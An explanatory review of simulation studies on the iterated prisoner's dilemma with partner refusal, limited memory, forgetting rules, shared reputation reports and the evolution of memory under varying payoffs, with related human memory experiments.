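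Refusal still lowers a defector's payoff much more than it lowers the payoff of the cooperator that refuses. But when rules compete, the defector's loss lowers the population average that φ uses for every group, so it helps the cooperators under all six rules equally. Only the cooperator that refuses bears the loss from refusing. In a uniform population, all cooperators bear that loss, and the benefit appears when they are compared with defectors. This difference alone could reverse the ranking.

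Giving wrongly refused cooperators a second chance accounts for roughly half of what an agent with ρ = 0.9 could gain by forgetting, in a population spread evenly over the 21 probabilities. If this agent never forgets anyone, in the long run it refuses all partners with ρ at or below 0.5, and it refuses a partner with a higher ρ with probability 2(1−ρ). Multiplying the probability of each refusal by the expected payoff of the lost game shows that about 51 percent of the points it gives up would have come from wrongly refused cooperators. The other 49 percent would have come from partners it was right to regard as defectors.

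The best evidence for second chances comes from the uniform populations, where extra games with real defectors raise the defectors' payoffs more than the cooperators' and push φ down. Even so, forgetting the least cooperative partners overtook forgetting the most cooperative at memory ratios above 0.9, and the most likely reason is that agents regained cooperators. The lower payoffs at full memory in the mixed population are weaker evidence, because extra games with defectors would also lower payoffs.

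A simulation with a negative sucker's payoff (S) would separate the two explanations, but Turker and Bingol varied only the rules and probabilities and kept the payoffs fixed. If S were −1, an agent with ρ = 0.9 would lose an average of 0.40 points per game with a partner whose ρ is 0.1, and still earn 2.80 with a partner like itself. The agent would therefore lose points by forgetting real defectors of this kind, but would still benefit from giving misjudged cooperators a second chance.

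The word "adaptation" in the title is also an overstatement, because the agents did not reproduce. The result shows only which rule earns most in a mixture of all six. If agents copied the most successful rule, the population would move toward one in which everybody forgets defectors. At memory ratios below 0.75, cooperators do worse in that population than in one where everybody forgets cooperators or forgets at random.

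### Do people remember cheaters?

When Cetin and Bingol made their agents forget cooperators first, they cited research by evolutionary psychologists suggesting that social exchange requires a mechanism for detecting cheaters but not one for detecting altruists. If human memory works this way, people should remember cheaters better than cooperators. A 1996 experiment by Mealey, Daood and Krage seemed to confirm this for faces, but researchers have since had difficulty reproducing the result.

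In *Do people differentially remember cheaters?*, Barclay and Lalumière (2006) showed 164 undergraduates 40 faces, each with a description of the person as a cheater, trustworthy, an altruist or neutral. A week later, the students had to pick these faces out of a set of 80. They recognized cheaters no better than the others, and a second experiment with a slightly different method produced some evidence of better memory for altruists.

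Barclay proposed in 2008 that people remember cheaters better only when cheaters are rare. Volstorf, Rieskamp and Stevens (2011), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Rare*, tested this with a repeated prisoner's dilemma that used the same payoffs as the simulations. The 126 participants each played 20 computer partners ten times. Depending on the group, 20, 50 or 80 percent of the partners always defected, and the rest played Tit-for-Tat. Participants took a surprise memory test 10 to 15 minutes after the games and again about a week later. They saw the 20 partners' faces mixed with 20 new ones and said whether they knew each face and whether the person was a cooperator or a defector.

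The analysis left out 27 participants who had rarely cooperated and so had seen little cooperation in return. In the short-term test, 89 percent of those who had met few defectors remembered defectors better, and 93 percent of those who had met few cooperators remembered cooperators better. When the types were equally common, 84 percent remembered both equally well. The pattern was nearly the same a week later.

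Part of this effect follows from how Volstorf and colleagues scored memory. To correct for guessing, they took each participant's accuracy for a type of partner and subtracted the share of known faces that the participant had assigned to that type. With 4 defectors among 20 partners, someone with a perfect memory would score 1 − 0.2 = 0.8 for defectors and 1 − 0.8 = 0.2 for cooperators, and would seem to remember the rare type better without having forgotten anybody. This is a concern because participants recognized 99 percent of the faces in the first test. Volstorf and colleagues still found a rarity effect with other scoring methods, but one of these favors the rare type even more. Bell, Buchner and Musch (2010) provide firmer support. They used a statistical model that separates memory from guessing and found the effect both in their own data and in Barclay's.

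Studies of source memory, meaning memory for the context in which one met a person, do find an advantage for cheaters. Bell and Buchner (2012), in *How Adaptive Is Memory for Cheaters?*, attribute it to a general tendency to remember threatening and unusual information, as does the book chapter *Remembering Cheaters* (2022). An experiment by Mieth, Bell and Buchner (2016), in *Cognitive Load Does Not Affect the Behavioral and Cognitive Foundations of Social Cooperation*, fits this account. Participants had better source memory for cheaters than for cooperators if the faces looked trustworthy, which made the cheating surprising, but not if they looked untrustworthy. Unexpected kindness also seems to be memorable. According to Lewandowsky, in *Remembering Florence Nightingale in your rough neighborhood*, people who expect bad behavior remember kindness as well as people without such expectations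 remember aggression.

Several recent studies find that people remember cooperative partners well too:

- Schaper, Horn and colleagues (2022), in *Adaptive prospective memory for faces of cheaters and cooperators*, had people play a prisoner's dilemma and then asked them to carry out an action whenever certain faces reappeared. They remembered to do so more often for both cheaters and cooperators than for neutral partners. Emotional descriptions of the people did not have this effect.
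- In a trust game reported in *Social versus nonsocial visual cues of trustworthiness uniquely influence trust related behavior*, participants recognized partners who often returned their trust slightly better than those who rarely did. The averages were 3.73 and 3.48 on a scale from −6 to 6, a very small difference.
- Levy, Sklenar and colleagues (2023), in *Evidence for a memory advantage for prosocial behaviors*, compared helpful people with people whose behavior benefited nobody else. In the first experiment, participants remembered their impressions of the helpful ones better, with 65 percent correct against 48. The helpful people were twice as numerous, however, and in a second experiment with equal numbers both figures were 61 percent.

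In an experiment from *Memory and metamemory for social interactions*, participants predicted that they would recognize cheaters' faces better than cooperators' and recall cheating better than cooperation.

Among the simulated rules, forgetting the majority comes closest to remembering the rare type. It did worse than forgetting cooperators in the 2014 study because the agents accept every stranger, whatever the population is like. Volstorf and colleagues instead describe remembering one type and inferring the other, so a person in a population of cheaters could remember the few cooperators and distrust everyone else. With 80 pure defectors among 100 agents and room for 20 records, a cooperator that forgets the majority remembers the 19 other cooperators but still plays every defector at every meeting. Each time every pair meets once, a cooperator earns 57 points and a defector 179.

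If agents refused everyone they had no record of, defectors would earn nothing and the cooperators would keep their 57 points. But an agent that started with no records would never find the 19 cooperators. To find them, it would have to play every other agent once, which gives each defector one game before the agent can refuse it. If agents cooperate with fixed probabilities, it would also miss about one in ten of the cooperators with ρ = 0.9, because they happened to defect in that game.

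## Using other agents' estimates

An agent can learn about a stranger from others that have already played against it. Cinar and Bingol let agents with limited memory ask the partners they remember about a stranger before deciding whether to play. Such reports can help an agent avoid a loss to a defector, but they can also spread one agent's mistaken judgement to many others.

### Asking remembered partners

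Cinar and Bingol represent who knows whom as a directed graph in which each agent is a node. When agents i and j play for the first time, the graph gains an arrow from i to j and another from j to i. The arrow from i to j carries i's perceived cooperation ratio for j. One agent can forget the other without being forgotten, so one arrow can disappear while the other stays.

When agent i meets agent k, it decides in these steps:

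1. If i remembers k, it uses its own estimate and plays if that is above 0.5.
2. Otherwise, i asks every partner in its memory. Each one that remembers k replies with its own estimate of k.
3. If nobody replies, i plays.
4. If there are replies, i combines them into one estimate and plays if that is above 0.5.

Agents can combine replies in three ways. Optimists take the highest estimate, pessimists take the lowest, and realists take the average. For comparison, some runs used "self-assured" agents, which never ask and accept all strangers.

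Agents do not store reports, so an agent that refuses to play a stranger because of bad reports has to ask again at their next meeting. After even a single game with the stranger, it uses its own record from then on instead of reports. Agents also ask for reports from partners they refuse to play, and every agent, including the defectors, replies truthfully.

The population consisted of 50 cooperators with ρ = 0.9 and 50 defectors with ρ = 0.1, and each pair met 30 times on average. Only cooperators asked for reports, and all the cooperators in a run combined them the same way. Every agent forgot cooperators first. Cinar and Bingol averaged 50 runs for each setting.

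### Averaging does best

Among cooperators that asked other agents for estimates, those that averaged the reports had the highest payoff ratio, φ, and those that used the highest report had the lowest. The table gives the memory ratio μ at which φ passes 1 and how often cooperators relied on reports once memory was ample.

| Cooperators' rule | φ passes 1 at μ of about | Judgements based on reports, per run | Share of these that were correct |
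|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 0.25 | 65,000 | nearly 100% |
| Lowest | 0.25 | 95,000 | just under 80% |
| Never ask | 0.30 | none | – |
| Highest | 0.35 | falls to almost none | between 60% and just over 90% |

Asking other agents for their estimates therefore reduced the memory cooperators needed, unless they believed the best report, in which case they needed more memory than if they had never asked.

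Averaging is more reliable, as a short calculation shows. Suppose each agent that replies has played the stranger once. A cooperator with ρ = 0.9 then gets a ratio of 0.67 from nine in ten of them and 0.33 from the rest, and a defector gets the reverse.

| Number of replies | Highest: accepts a defector | Lowest: refuses a cooperator | Average: refuses a cooperator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
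| 5 | 41% | 41% | 0.9% |
| 10 | 65% | 65% | 0.2% |

More replies make the average more accurate but make the other two rules worse, because the chance that at least one reply is misleading increases.

Pessimists' mistakes tend to last longer than optimists'. An optimist that accepts a defector plays it, gets a record of its own and usually refuses it from then on. A pessimist that refuses a cooperator gets no record, so it asks other agents again at the next meeting and may refuse again. This is why pessimists relied on reports so often. They made about 20,000 wrong judgements in each run, nearly all of them refusals of cooperators. Since cooperators have about 73,500 chances to judge one another, pessimists turned away other cooperators more than a quarter of the time.

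Pessimists nevertheless had a higher φ than optimists at most memory sizes. Cinar and Bingol do not report the payoffs of the two types separately, and if defectors earn almost nothing, φ changes little when cooperators lose income. Pessimists may therefore have had a higher φ because they kept defectors' payoffs low, even if they earned less themselves.

Agents that averaged reports had few such losses. Their 65,000 judgements were nearly all correct, and cooperators meet defectors about 75,000 times in a run, so these agents must have refused many defectors without ever playing them. An agent that never asks for reports has to play each defector at least once.

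### Why reports do harm when memory is small

At a memory ratio near 0.2, cooperators that asked for reports did worse than those that did not, regardless of how they combined the reports. Cinar and Bingol found the same dip when they changed the number of meetings per pair to 10, 100 or 200.

The dip occurs where reports first become common. If records are spread evenly over the population, an agent that remembers 5 of 100 agents has a 23 percent chance that at least one of them knows a given stranger. The chance rises to 65 percent with 10 remembered agents and 99 percent with 20.

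These reports are almost all negative because agents forget cooperators first. An agent with a short memory soon forgets every partner it perceives as a cooperator, so it can only report on partners it perceives as defectors. Even an optimist, which relies on the highest estimate it receives, refuses to play with the stranger because that estimate is still negative.

Warnings about real defectors are useful, but many warnings are about cooperators that happened to defect in their first game. Such a cooperator loses that partner even without reports, and with reports it also loses every stranger who asks that partner.

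At this memory ratio, Görkem and Bingol found that each cooperator remembered about 7 other cooperators and wrongly perceived at least 6 of them as defectors. If these errors are spread evenly, a cooperator that asks its 7 cooperative partners about another cooperator has about a 60 percent chance of hearing at least one false warning. If two cooperators each independently refuse the other half the time, only a quarter of their meetings lead to a game.

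Reports become useful again when agents have room to remember cooperators and can recommend them to others. This happens earlier than the number of defectors would suggest, because an agent that refuses a defector based on a report does not use a memory slot for it. Pessimists stopped filling their memory at a ratio of about 0.3, and realists at about 0.55.

A forgetting rule that works well for an agent acting alone can therefore make that agent a poor source for others. In the master's thesis behind the model, *Recommendation extension to the iterated prisoner's dilemma game*, Çınar (2019) found that the best forgetting rule for agents that receive reports depends on how much memory they have.

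### Averaging ratios or pooling games

An average gives every report the same weight, whether it comes from one game or twenty. Görkem and Bingol instead have agents share their counts. The agent adds up all reported cooperations and defections and applies the rule of succession to the totals.

Suppose one agent has seen the stranger cooperate in 18 of 20 games, while another has played it once and seen it defect. Their perceived cooperation ratios for it are 0.86 and 0.33.

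| Reports about the stranger | Average of the ratios | Pooled games |
|---|---|---|
| 18 of 20, 0 of 1 | 0.60 | 0.83 |
| 18 of 20, 0 of 1, 0 of 1, 0 of 1 | 0.47 | 0.76 |

In the second row, three estimates based on one game each outweigh the other twenty games, so an agent that averages the estimates refuses a partner that has cooperated in 18 of 23 games.

Such mixtures of reports are common because agents refuse to play with partners who have bad records, so those records stay short while good ones grow. Averaging the reported ratios gives the short records too much weight, and pooling the games removes this bias. A partner with ρ = 0.9 cooperates with probability 0.9 in every game, and an agent that stops early only contributes fewer games to the total, so the pooled ratio approaches 0.9 as the number of reports grows.

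Pooling can't help if the good records no longer exist. Görkem and Bingol's agents pooled their counts, but φ still dropped sharply at a memory ratio of 0.2 when there was no tolerance. The two papers don't show how much pooling helps in practice, because Görkem and Bingol changed the defectors' behavior in the same model and did not run a version with averaging.

Görkem and Bingol also treat reports more strictly than an agent's own experience. Tolerance covers only an agent's own games, so an agent refuses a stranger at once if the reports put the stranger's perceived cooperation ratio at or below the threshold. They argue that reports combine the experience of several agents, so the stranger is already well known. But the stranger is not well known if only one agent replies and has played it only once. A single defection in that game would make the agent refuse the stranger, although it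 would tolerate the same defection in a game of its own.

### Two meanings of optimism

The two papers seem to disagree about optimism because they use the word for different things. In Cinar and Bingol's earlier model, an optimist believes the best report about a stranger, and optimists do worst among the cooperators that ask for reports. Görkem and Bingol conclude that cooperators should be optimistic, but their optimist gives partners more chances, through a lower threshold or more trial games before judgement.

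An agent that believes the best report becomes more credulous as it hears from more agents. With ten replies, it accepts nearly two defectors in three, although nine in ten of the replies about a defector are warnings. Giving more chances does limited harm, since a tolerance of three guarantees each defector only three games. The agent also learns from those games itself, whereas under the best-report rule it ignores most of the evidence it receives.

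The two results are therefore compatible. An agent could average or pool reports about strangers and still forgive a partner's first defection. Görkem and Bingol's cooperators do this when they use a threshold of 0.3. They also apply this threshold to pooled reports, so a single reported defection does not make them refuse a stranger.

### False, repeated and missing reports

Both models assume that agents report honestly, and both papers suggest false reports as an extension. The damage from a lie depends on how agents combine reports. A single false report can make an optimist accept a defector or a pessimist refuse a cooperator.

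Averaging agents' ratios is harder to manipulate than pooling their counts. Suppose ten honest agents have each played a defector once, and one of them saw it cooperate. The average of their ratios is 0.37. If an eleventh agent falsely reports a ratio of 1, the average rises only to 0.42, and the agent that asked still refuses. If the agents pool their counts instead, the liar can raise the estimate from 0.17 to 0.69 by claiming 20 cooperations in 20 games. Pooling gives more weight to agents that report more games, so a liar can gain influence by inventing games.

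Counting the same game more than once also distorts the pooled estimate. The two models avoid this because agents report only games that they played themselves. If they also passed on what they had heard, one defection could reach an agent through three others and be counted three times, which would lower the estimate from 0.33 to 0.20.

An agent's failure to reply can also be informative. Görkem and Bingol's defectors accept every game, so they keep no records and never ask for or give reports. Görkem and Bingol mention a reviewer's suggestion that cooperators could become suspicious of agents that never respond. A cooperator that remembers a random fifth of the population cannot answer 80 percent of questions, while a defector cannot answer any. If an agent is initially as likely to be a defector as a cooperator, ten unanswered questions about different agents would raise the odds that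 it is a defector to about 9 to 1.

If nobody recognizes a stranger, the right conclusion depends on whether agents tend to forget cooperators or defectors. In Görkem and Bingol's simulation with a memory ratio of 0.2, each cooperator remembered about 13 of the 50 defectors but only 7 of the 49 other cooperators. If seven such agents all fail to recognize a stranger, the odds are almost 3 to 1 that it is a cooperator, so it makes sense to accept it. If agents forgot defectors first, their failure to recognize the stranger would be a reason to suspect it.

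### Checking reports against experience

Teacy, Patel and colleagues (2006) present *TRAVOS*, a trust model for software agents that provide services to one another. Like Görkem and Bingol's model, it pools counts of good and bad outcomes. Teacy and colleagues show that the result is as good as if the agent had observed everything itself, provided that the partner behaves the same way toward everyone and the agents reporting on it tell the truth. Fixed-probability agents always meet the first condition, because their ρ is the same whoever they play.

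An agent in TRAVOS asks others for reports whenever it has too little evidence of its own, and adds them to its counts. In the Bogazici models, an agent asks only about strangers, so it never consults anyone about a cooperator that it refuses after a single defection. With the TRAVOS approach, three reports of 4 cooperations in 5 games each would raise its estimate of that cooperator from 0.33 to 0.72, and the two would play again.

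To guard against lies, Teacy and colleagues have each agent track how well another agent's past reports matched what happened next. They divide the scale from 0 to 1 into five equal intervals. If an agent hears an estimate of 0.7, it looks up the earlier cases in which the same source gave an estimate between 0.6 and 0.8, and tallies how those partners then behaved. From this tally it calculates the probability that the true rate lies in that interval, which it uses as the source's accuracy.

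The agent then moves the report toward "no information", and moves it further when the accuracy is lower. A source with no track record starts with an accuracy of 0.2, the width of one interval. If it claims 18 cooperations in 18 games, the agent counts this as about 0.9 cooperations and 0.3 defections. At an accuracy of 0.5, the same claim would count as 3.4 cooperations and 0.7 defections. Large claims shrink the most, so a liar gains little influence by inventing experience.

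Teacy and colleagues tested TRAVOS with 101 service providers, whose reliability ranged evenly from 0 to 1, and 20 sources that reported on them. Lying sources inverted their estimates, reporting 0.1 instead of 0.9, for example. They compared TRAVOS with an extended version of Jøsang and Ismail's system that ignores reports far from the majority view. When some of the sources lied, TRAVOS had an average error at or below that of the majority method, and its error fell as agents gained experience with the sources. Both methods did better than assuming 0.5 for every provider when half the sources lied, and worse when all of them lied, though TRAVOS still had the smaller error in that case.

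With half the sources lying and only ten earlier interactions with each source, agents that combined reports with their own experience were also temporarily less accurate than agents that used only their own experience. The effect disappeared with 20 interactions.

This method would work only partly in a model where agents can refuse to play. An agent that acts on false praise plays the defector and finds out that the praise was wrong, but an agent that acts on a false warning refuses to play and so can never check the warning. A slanderer would therefore keep its credibility unless agents sometimes played partners they had heard bad things about.

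### Whom to ask and how much to rely on the answer

Agents could also accept reports only from partners they trust. Cavaliere, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Cooperation and social organization depend on weighing private and public reputations*, compared two types of agents that play every game and decide each time whether to cooperate. Both types keep a relationship score for every other agent, which rises when that agent cooperates with them and falls when it defects. Friend-focused agents listen only to agents with a positive score. The others, named after the psychologist Fritz Heider, also listen to their enemies but reverse what they hear, so they tend to trust an enemy's enemy.

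When Heider agents put other agents' opinions before their own experience, their populations split into two hostile camps and defectors could invade. Friend-focused agents did best when they cooperated if either their own experience or their friends' opinion was favorable. They then kept out both defectors and Heider agents and reached high, stable cooperation. When they strongly favored one source over the other, they still resisted defectors but often failed to cooperate with one another. All agents in these simulations shared their opinions honestly, so the splits came from how agents used those opinions.

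This advice would be difficult to follow in the Bogazici models when agents have little memory, because an agent that forgets cooperators first has deleted nearly all the partners it trusts and has hardly anyone left to ask.

The value of reports also depends on how often the same agents meet. *An Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Dynamics of Cooperation in Small Groups* (Phelps, 2016) models agents that can base their help on their own experience or on a reputation that everyone shares. In groups of intermediate size, both kinds of strategy coexist. As groups grow, an agent is less likely to meet the same partner again, so its own records become less useful.

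### Judging from several observed acts

Agents can also learn about a stranger by watching how it treats others. Models of indirect reciprocity usually assume this. In these models, people help those with a good reputation and earn one by helping. Often, one observed act decides whether a person counts as good or bad. If everyone forms a private opinion in this way, people disagree about one another and cooperation can collapse.

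Michel-Mata, Kawakatsu and colleagues (2024), in *The evolution of private reputations in information-abundant landscapes*, let observers watch several of a person's acts and judge the person good if a minimum share of the acts was good. The simplest rule that worked, "look twice, forgive once", was to watch two acts and accept the person if at least one was good. In their main example, helping cost 1 and gave the recipient 5, and mistaken acts and misjudged acts each occurred at a rate of 2 percent. A population using this rule could resist invasion by both people who always help and people who never help, and more than 99.8 percent of its interactions were cooperative. Observers who required both acts to be good did worse than those who saw only one, because a second look gave them another chance to see an isolated mistake.

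The refusal rule with a threshold of 0.5 and a tolerance of two is strict in the same way, because it counts a tie against the partner. After two games, "Look twice, forgive once" would wrongly refuse 1 percent of partners with ρ = 0.9 instead of 19 percent, but it would accept 19 percent of partners with ρ = 0.1 instead of 1 percent.

When the number of observed acts could evolve, populations usually settled on the smallest available number that was at least two, even though observing more carried no penalty. Michel-Mata and colleagues explain that better-informed observers are more likely to see a person as good, which lets less-informed observers defect occasionally without damaging their reputation.

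They also tested a fixed-probability agent, an intruder that cooperates with the same probability whatever its partner's reputation. It could invade a population where everyone used the same rule for judging others, but some mixtures of strict and lenient observers could keep it out.

In these models, a person who wants to withhold help from a defector has to defect, which can damage the person's own reputation. Some social norms therefore count defection against a bad person as good, but this works only if observers agree on who is bad. Refusing a game avoids this problem because it leaves no record of a defection, so others can judge an agent by a simple count of its moves.

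### Graded scores

*Quantitative assessment can stabilize indirect reciprocity under imperfect information* (Schmid, Ekbatani and colleagues, 2023) replaced the labels "good" and "bad" with a score from −5 to 5. An observer adds a point for each act it approves of and subtracts a point for each act it disapproves of. A person with a score of 0 or above counts as good. The paper applied this scoring to eight social norms that earlier work had shown to sustain cooperation when everyone shares the same reputations.

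Observers held private opinions and misread 5 percent of acts. The followers of each norm competed with people who always help and people who never help. With graded scores, the followers of three of the eight norms each made up more than 80 percent of the population in the long run, and those of a fourth made up almost 70 percent. With two labels, only one norm did as well. The three best norms kept cooperation above 80 percent even when observers misread 10 percent of acts. Graded scores help because one misread act rarely changes whether a person counts as good.

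A score of this kind works like the number of cooperations minus the number of defections, but with a limit. A person with a score of 5 counts as bad after six bad acts in a row, however long they behaved well before. Without the limit, the number of bad acts needed would keep growing with the number of good ones.

Schmid and colleagues found that cooperation was highest with an intermediate number of levels, because the large buffer in a finer scale also protects defectors that observers have wrongly come to see as good. The best number depends on the norm. The one norm that already did well with two labels fell from 89 to 46 percent of the population when the scale had three levels instead.

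### Learning to assign reputations

In all of these models, the researcher decides how agents turn observations into a judgement. In *Bottom-Up Reputation Promotes Cooperation with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Ren, Yao and colleagues, 2025), 400 agents on a grid learn how to do this themselves. Each agent trains one neural network to choose whether to cooperate or defect with its four neighbors, and another to rate those neighbors between 0 and 1. The agent learns to give ratings that lead its neighbors to act in ways that benefit it.

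The agents learned to give defectors ratings close to 0 and were slower to give cooperators high ones. In a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 1.3 for exploiting a partner, 1 for mutual cooperation, 0 for mutual defection and −0.3 for being exploited, 98 percent of moves were cooperative. Cooperation disappeared without ratings, and also when agents could see the ratings but their rewards did not depend on them.

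That last result shows how much the design contributes. Ren and colleagues multiply part of each agent's reward by its reputation, so a bad rating automatically lowers the reward, whereas in the refusal models a bad rating hurts an agent only if others act on it.

Ren and colleagues also varied how strongly agents tried to match the ratings that others gave to the same neighbor. Cooperation was highest at a weight of 0.2, where 0 means agents ignore others' ratings and 1 means agreement counts as much as their own reward. In the hardest version of the game they tested, a weight of 1 gave the worst result.

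## Letting cooperation probability and memory evolve

In the Bogazici simulations described so far, each agent has a fixed cooperation probability ρ and a fixed memory size. Cetin and Bingol let both evolve in their 2016 paper. Agents that score well have more offspring, and the offspring inherit both traits. Cooperators as a group do better when they remember defectors, but each agent's own score determines whether memory survives.

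### The evolutionary model

Each of 100 agents is born with a memory ratio μ and a probability of defecting, 1−ρ, both fixed for life. Every pair meets 30 times on average, so a generation lasts 148,500 rounds. Agents use a threshold of 0.5, with no tolerance, to decide whether to refuse a partner, and they forget perceived cooperators first.

The program then replaces the whole generation. It draws 100 parents at random, with chances proportional to fitness, and each child copies both traits from its single parent. With probability 0.05, one of the child's traits instead gets a new value drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. The first generation's traits are also random, so both averages start near 0.5. A run lasts 500 generations.

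Scores can be negative in some versions of the game, so Cetin and Bingol subtract the lowest score in the generation from everyone's score and divide by the total. The agent with the lowest score therefore never reproduces.

### Why memory disappears with the standard payoffs

With the payoffs 0, 1, 3 and 5, average memory shrank throughout, whether the population was mostly cooperating or mostly defecting. Cooperation rose at first, because a memory ratio near 0.5 was enough to exclude many defectors. Once memory had shrunk, defectors took over. The average path of 50 runs ended close to μ = 0 and ρ = 0.

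Having memory does not itself lower an agent's payoff in this model, so agents lose it only because of how they use it. A defector that remembers other defectors refuses to play them and gives up 1 point per game. A cooperator that remembers its partners refuses to play some other cooperators because they happened to defect in their first games together.

If everyone has ρ = 0.9 and remembers everyone, only 64 percent of pairs still play each other in the long run. A mutant without memory refuses nobody, so it loses only the 20 percent of partners that wrongly refuse it and keeps playing with the other 80 percent. It earns about a quarter more than the rest, so its offspring spread.

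Refusing real defectors does not make up for this loss, because it helps all cooperators equally while only the agent that refuses gives up a game. Memory is therefore a kind of public good, and agents without it benefit from the refusals of others until too few agents with memory remain to refuse defectors.

### The threat and greed factors

Cetin and Bingol expected memory to be worth more if a partner's defection made a player lose points instead of gaining only a few. To vary this loss, they set T to 1 and described the other payoffs with two numbers, a threat factor and a greed factor. They call these α and β, but those letters already stand for the refusal threshold and tolerance, so here they are a and g.

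| Your payoff | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| You cooperate | 1 − g | 1 − a − g |
| You defect | 1 | 1 − a |

A partner's defection costs you a, whatever you do, and your own cooperation costs you g, whatever your partner does. An agent that cooperates with probability p therefore earns, against a partner that cooperates with probability q, an average of

1 − gp − a(1−q)

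per game. Both conditions for a repeated prisoner's dilemma hold if 0 < g < a. If g exceeds 1, even mutual cooperation loses points.

At a = 1, mutual defection gives a payoff of 0, the same as a cancelled game. When a is greater than 1, it gives less than a cancelled game, which Cetin and Bingol call the presence of threat. The donation game, in which a player gives its partner a benefit b at a cost c to itself, has a = 1 and g = c/b.

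They treat every case with a ≤ 1 as free of threat and say that a player then never loses points by being defected on. This is not quite right, because S = 1−a−g is negative when a+g exceeds 1. With a = 0.9 and g = 0.3, a cooperator loses 0.2 points to a defector, while two defectors earn 0.1 each. Cooperators then gain by refusing defectors, but defectors still don't gain by refusing each other.

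### What evolves under threat

Cetin and Bingol ran 20 simulations for each combination of a from 0 to 5 and g from 0 to 1.1, in steps of 0.1, and averaged the last 100 generations. Average memory jumped from its lowest values to its highest as a rose above 1, and greed (g) had no direct effect on it. Cooperation survived for some parameter values with threat, but it vanished at every level of threat when g exceeded 0.5.

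These averages can hide large swings. With payoffs of −7, −6, 4 and 5, which correspond to a = 2.2 and g = 0.2, a single run went through the following stages:

- Agents with large memories shut out the defectors, and by about generation 20 almost everyone cooperated.
- With few defectors left, memory mainly caused cooperators to refuse one another, so agents with small memories took over.
- Defectors spread through the forgetful population around generation 50.
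- The remaining cooperators with large memories, which Cetin and Bingol call "skeptic cooperators", took over again around generation 60.

The cycle repeated until about generation 150, when too few skeptics were left and defectors took over. These defectors had large memories, because under threat even a defector benefits from refusing to play with other defectors. A population can stay in this state, where hardly anyone plays, or escape and start cycling again.

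Szabó and Hauert found a similar cycle in *Evolutionary prisoner's dilemma games with optional participation*, where "loners" always decline to play and collect a small, certain payoff. Loners do better than defectors, defectors exploit cooperators, and cooperators do better than loners, so each type can replace another in turn. The skeptics differ from loners because they refuse only the partners they remember as defectors.

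A short calculation helps explain the limit on greed. Suppose everyone else always cooperates and remembers everyone, and one agent cooperates with a probability p slightly below 1. Each of its games is worth 1−gp, and each partner eventually refuses it with probability 2(1−p). In a long run, it earns about

(1−gp)(2p−1)

per meeting. Occasional defection raises this payoff only if g is greater than 2/3. If only a share m of the partners keep their records, the limit falls to 2m/(1+2m), which is 0.5 when half of them remember and 0.17 when a tenth do. The simulated limit of 0.5 is therefore plausible for populations with imperfect memory. The threat factor does not appear in the formula because the other agents never defect, so more threat can help only by making agents keep more memory.

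### How much threat cooperation can survive

Extreme threat also ended cooperation. To find an upper limit, Cetin and Bingol considered pure types with full memory and no mutation. Among N agents with d defectors and τ meetings per pair, a cooperator plays every other cooperator τ times and every defector once, and earns

τ(N−d−1)(1−g) + d(1−a−g).

A defector plays everyone once and earns

(N−d) + (d−1)(1−a).

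The cooperator suffers d defections and the defector d−1, since no agent plays itself. All but one of the a's therefore cancel, and the cooperator earns more if

a < (N−d−1)(τ(1−g)−1) − dg.

In the most favorable case, with one defector and no greed, the limit for N = 100 and τ = 30 is 98 × 29, or 2,842, which Cetin and Bingol round up to Nτ = 3,000. In simulations with the full range of cooperation probabilities and memory sizes, they saw no cooperation above a = 10 after 500 generations or above a = 20 after 2,500.

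The formula gives much lower limits when most agents defect:

| Defectors among 100 agents | Limit on a, g = 0 | Limit on a, g = 0.1 | Limit on a, g = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,842 | 2,548 | 1,960 |
| 50 | 1,421 | 1,269 | 965 |
| 90 | 261 | 225 | 153 |
| 98 | 29 | 16 | none |

A limit near 3,000 applies to a cooperative population facing its first defector. The last row gives the limits for two cooperators trying to spread among defectors, and those for g = 0 and g = 0.1 are close to the simulated limits. Spreading among defectors is harder than resisting a first defector, and populations that keep falling back into defection have to do it repeatedly, which probably explains part of the difference.

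Occasional defections by cooperators probably explain much of the rest. Two agents with ρ = 0.9 each defect in one game out of ten. Even without greed, they lose points on average once a exceeds 10. At ρ = 0.95, the limit is 20. The formula leaves out these losses because its cooperators never defect.

### Does the result depend on the payoff matrix?

The standard payoffs do not fit the threat-and-greed form, because defecting gains 2 points against a cooperator but only 1 against a defector. Memory still shrank both with these payoffs and in the part of the grid where a is at most 1, so this difference does not seem to matter much. The payoff for not playing matters more.

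Subtracting 2 from each standard payoff gives −2, −1, 1 and 3. The differences between these payoffs stay the same, but a cancelled game, still worth 0, now beats mutual defection. *Evolutionary Games on Networks and Payoff Invariance Under Replicator Dynamics* (Luthi, Tomassini and Pestelacci, 2009) shows why such a shift changes evolution when agents play different numbers of games. Its players sit on a network and add up their payoffs from all their neighbors. A constant added to every payoff counts once per neighbor, so a positive constant favors players with many neighbors and a negative one harms them. In the refusal model, the constant likewise favors or harms agents that play many games.

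If everyone had to play everyone, the threat factor would hardly matter. Raising *a* lowers both payoffs in the "partner defects" column by the same amount. *Evolutionary game theory and the tower of Babel of cooperation* (2013) proves that such a change has no effect when evolution depends only on payoff differences and everyone faces the same mix of opponents. In a finite population, cooperators still have a small disadvantage because each of them faces one more defection than a defector does.

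Memory grows when a > 1 because not playing then gives a higher payoff than mutual defection. Raising a also widens the payoff gap between mutual cooperation and mutual defection, so a simulation with the shifted standard payoffs would be a cleaner test of this explanation.

Ashlock and colleagues offer a partial check from their own model, in which staying out gave a higher payoff than mutual defection. When they let the minimum tolerance level for accepting partners evolve over 2,000 generations in 196 runs, it rose from its usual 1.6 to about 2.1 on average. Above 2.1, a single defection against a cooperator ends the relationship. Average payoffs settled around 2.8, generally lower than with the level fixed at 1.6, partly because some intolerant populations stopped playing. When the weight on past experience evolved instead, it fell to a very low level on average, and payoffs were again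 lower.

Refusal thus became stricter where the payoff for not playing was high, as memory did in the 2016 model. The comparison is loose, though, because these players could react to their partners' moves and the program ranked them by average payoff rather than total score. Losing partners therefore harmed them less. Ashlock and colleagues also warn that their selection method, which copied the best 20 of 30 players unchanged into the next generation, may have influenced the outcomes.

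### Does it depend on the fitness formula or the refusal rule?

Rescaling fitness preserves the order of the scores, so the same agents do better than average with or without it. It also makes T irrelevant, since multiplying all scores by the same number doesn't change the rescaled fitness. Cetin and Bingol confirmed this with T at 5, 50 and 100.

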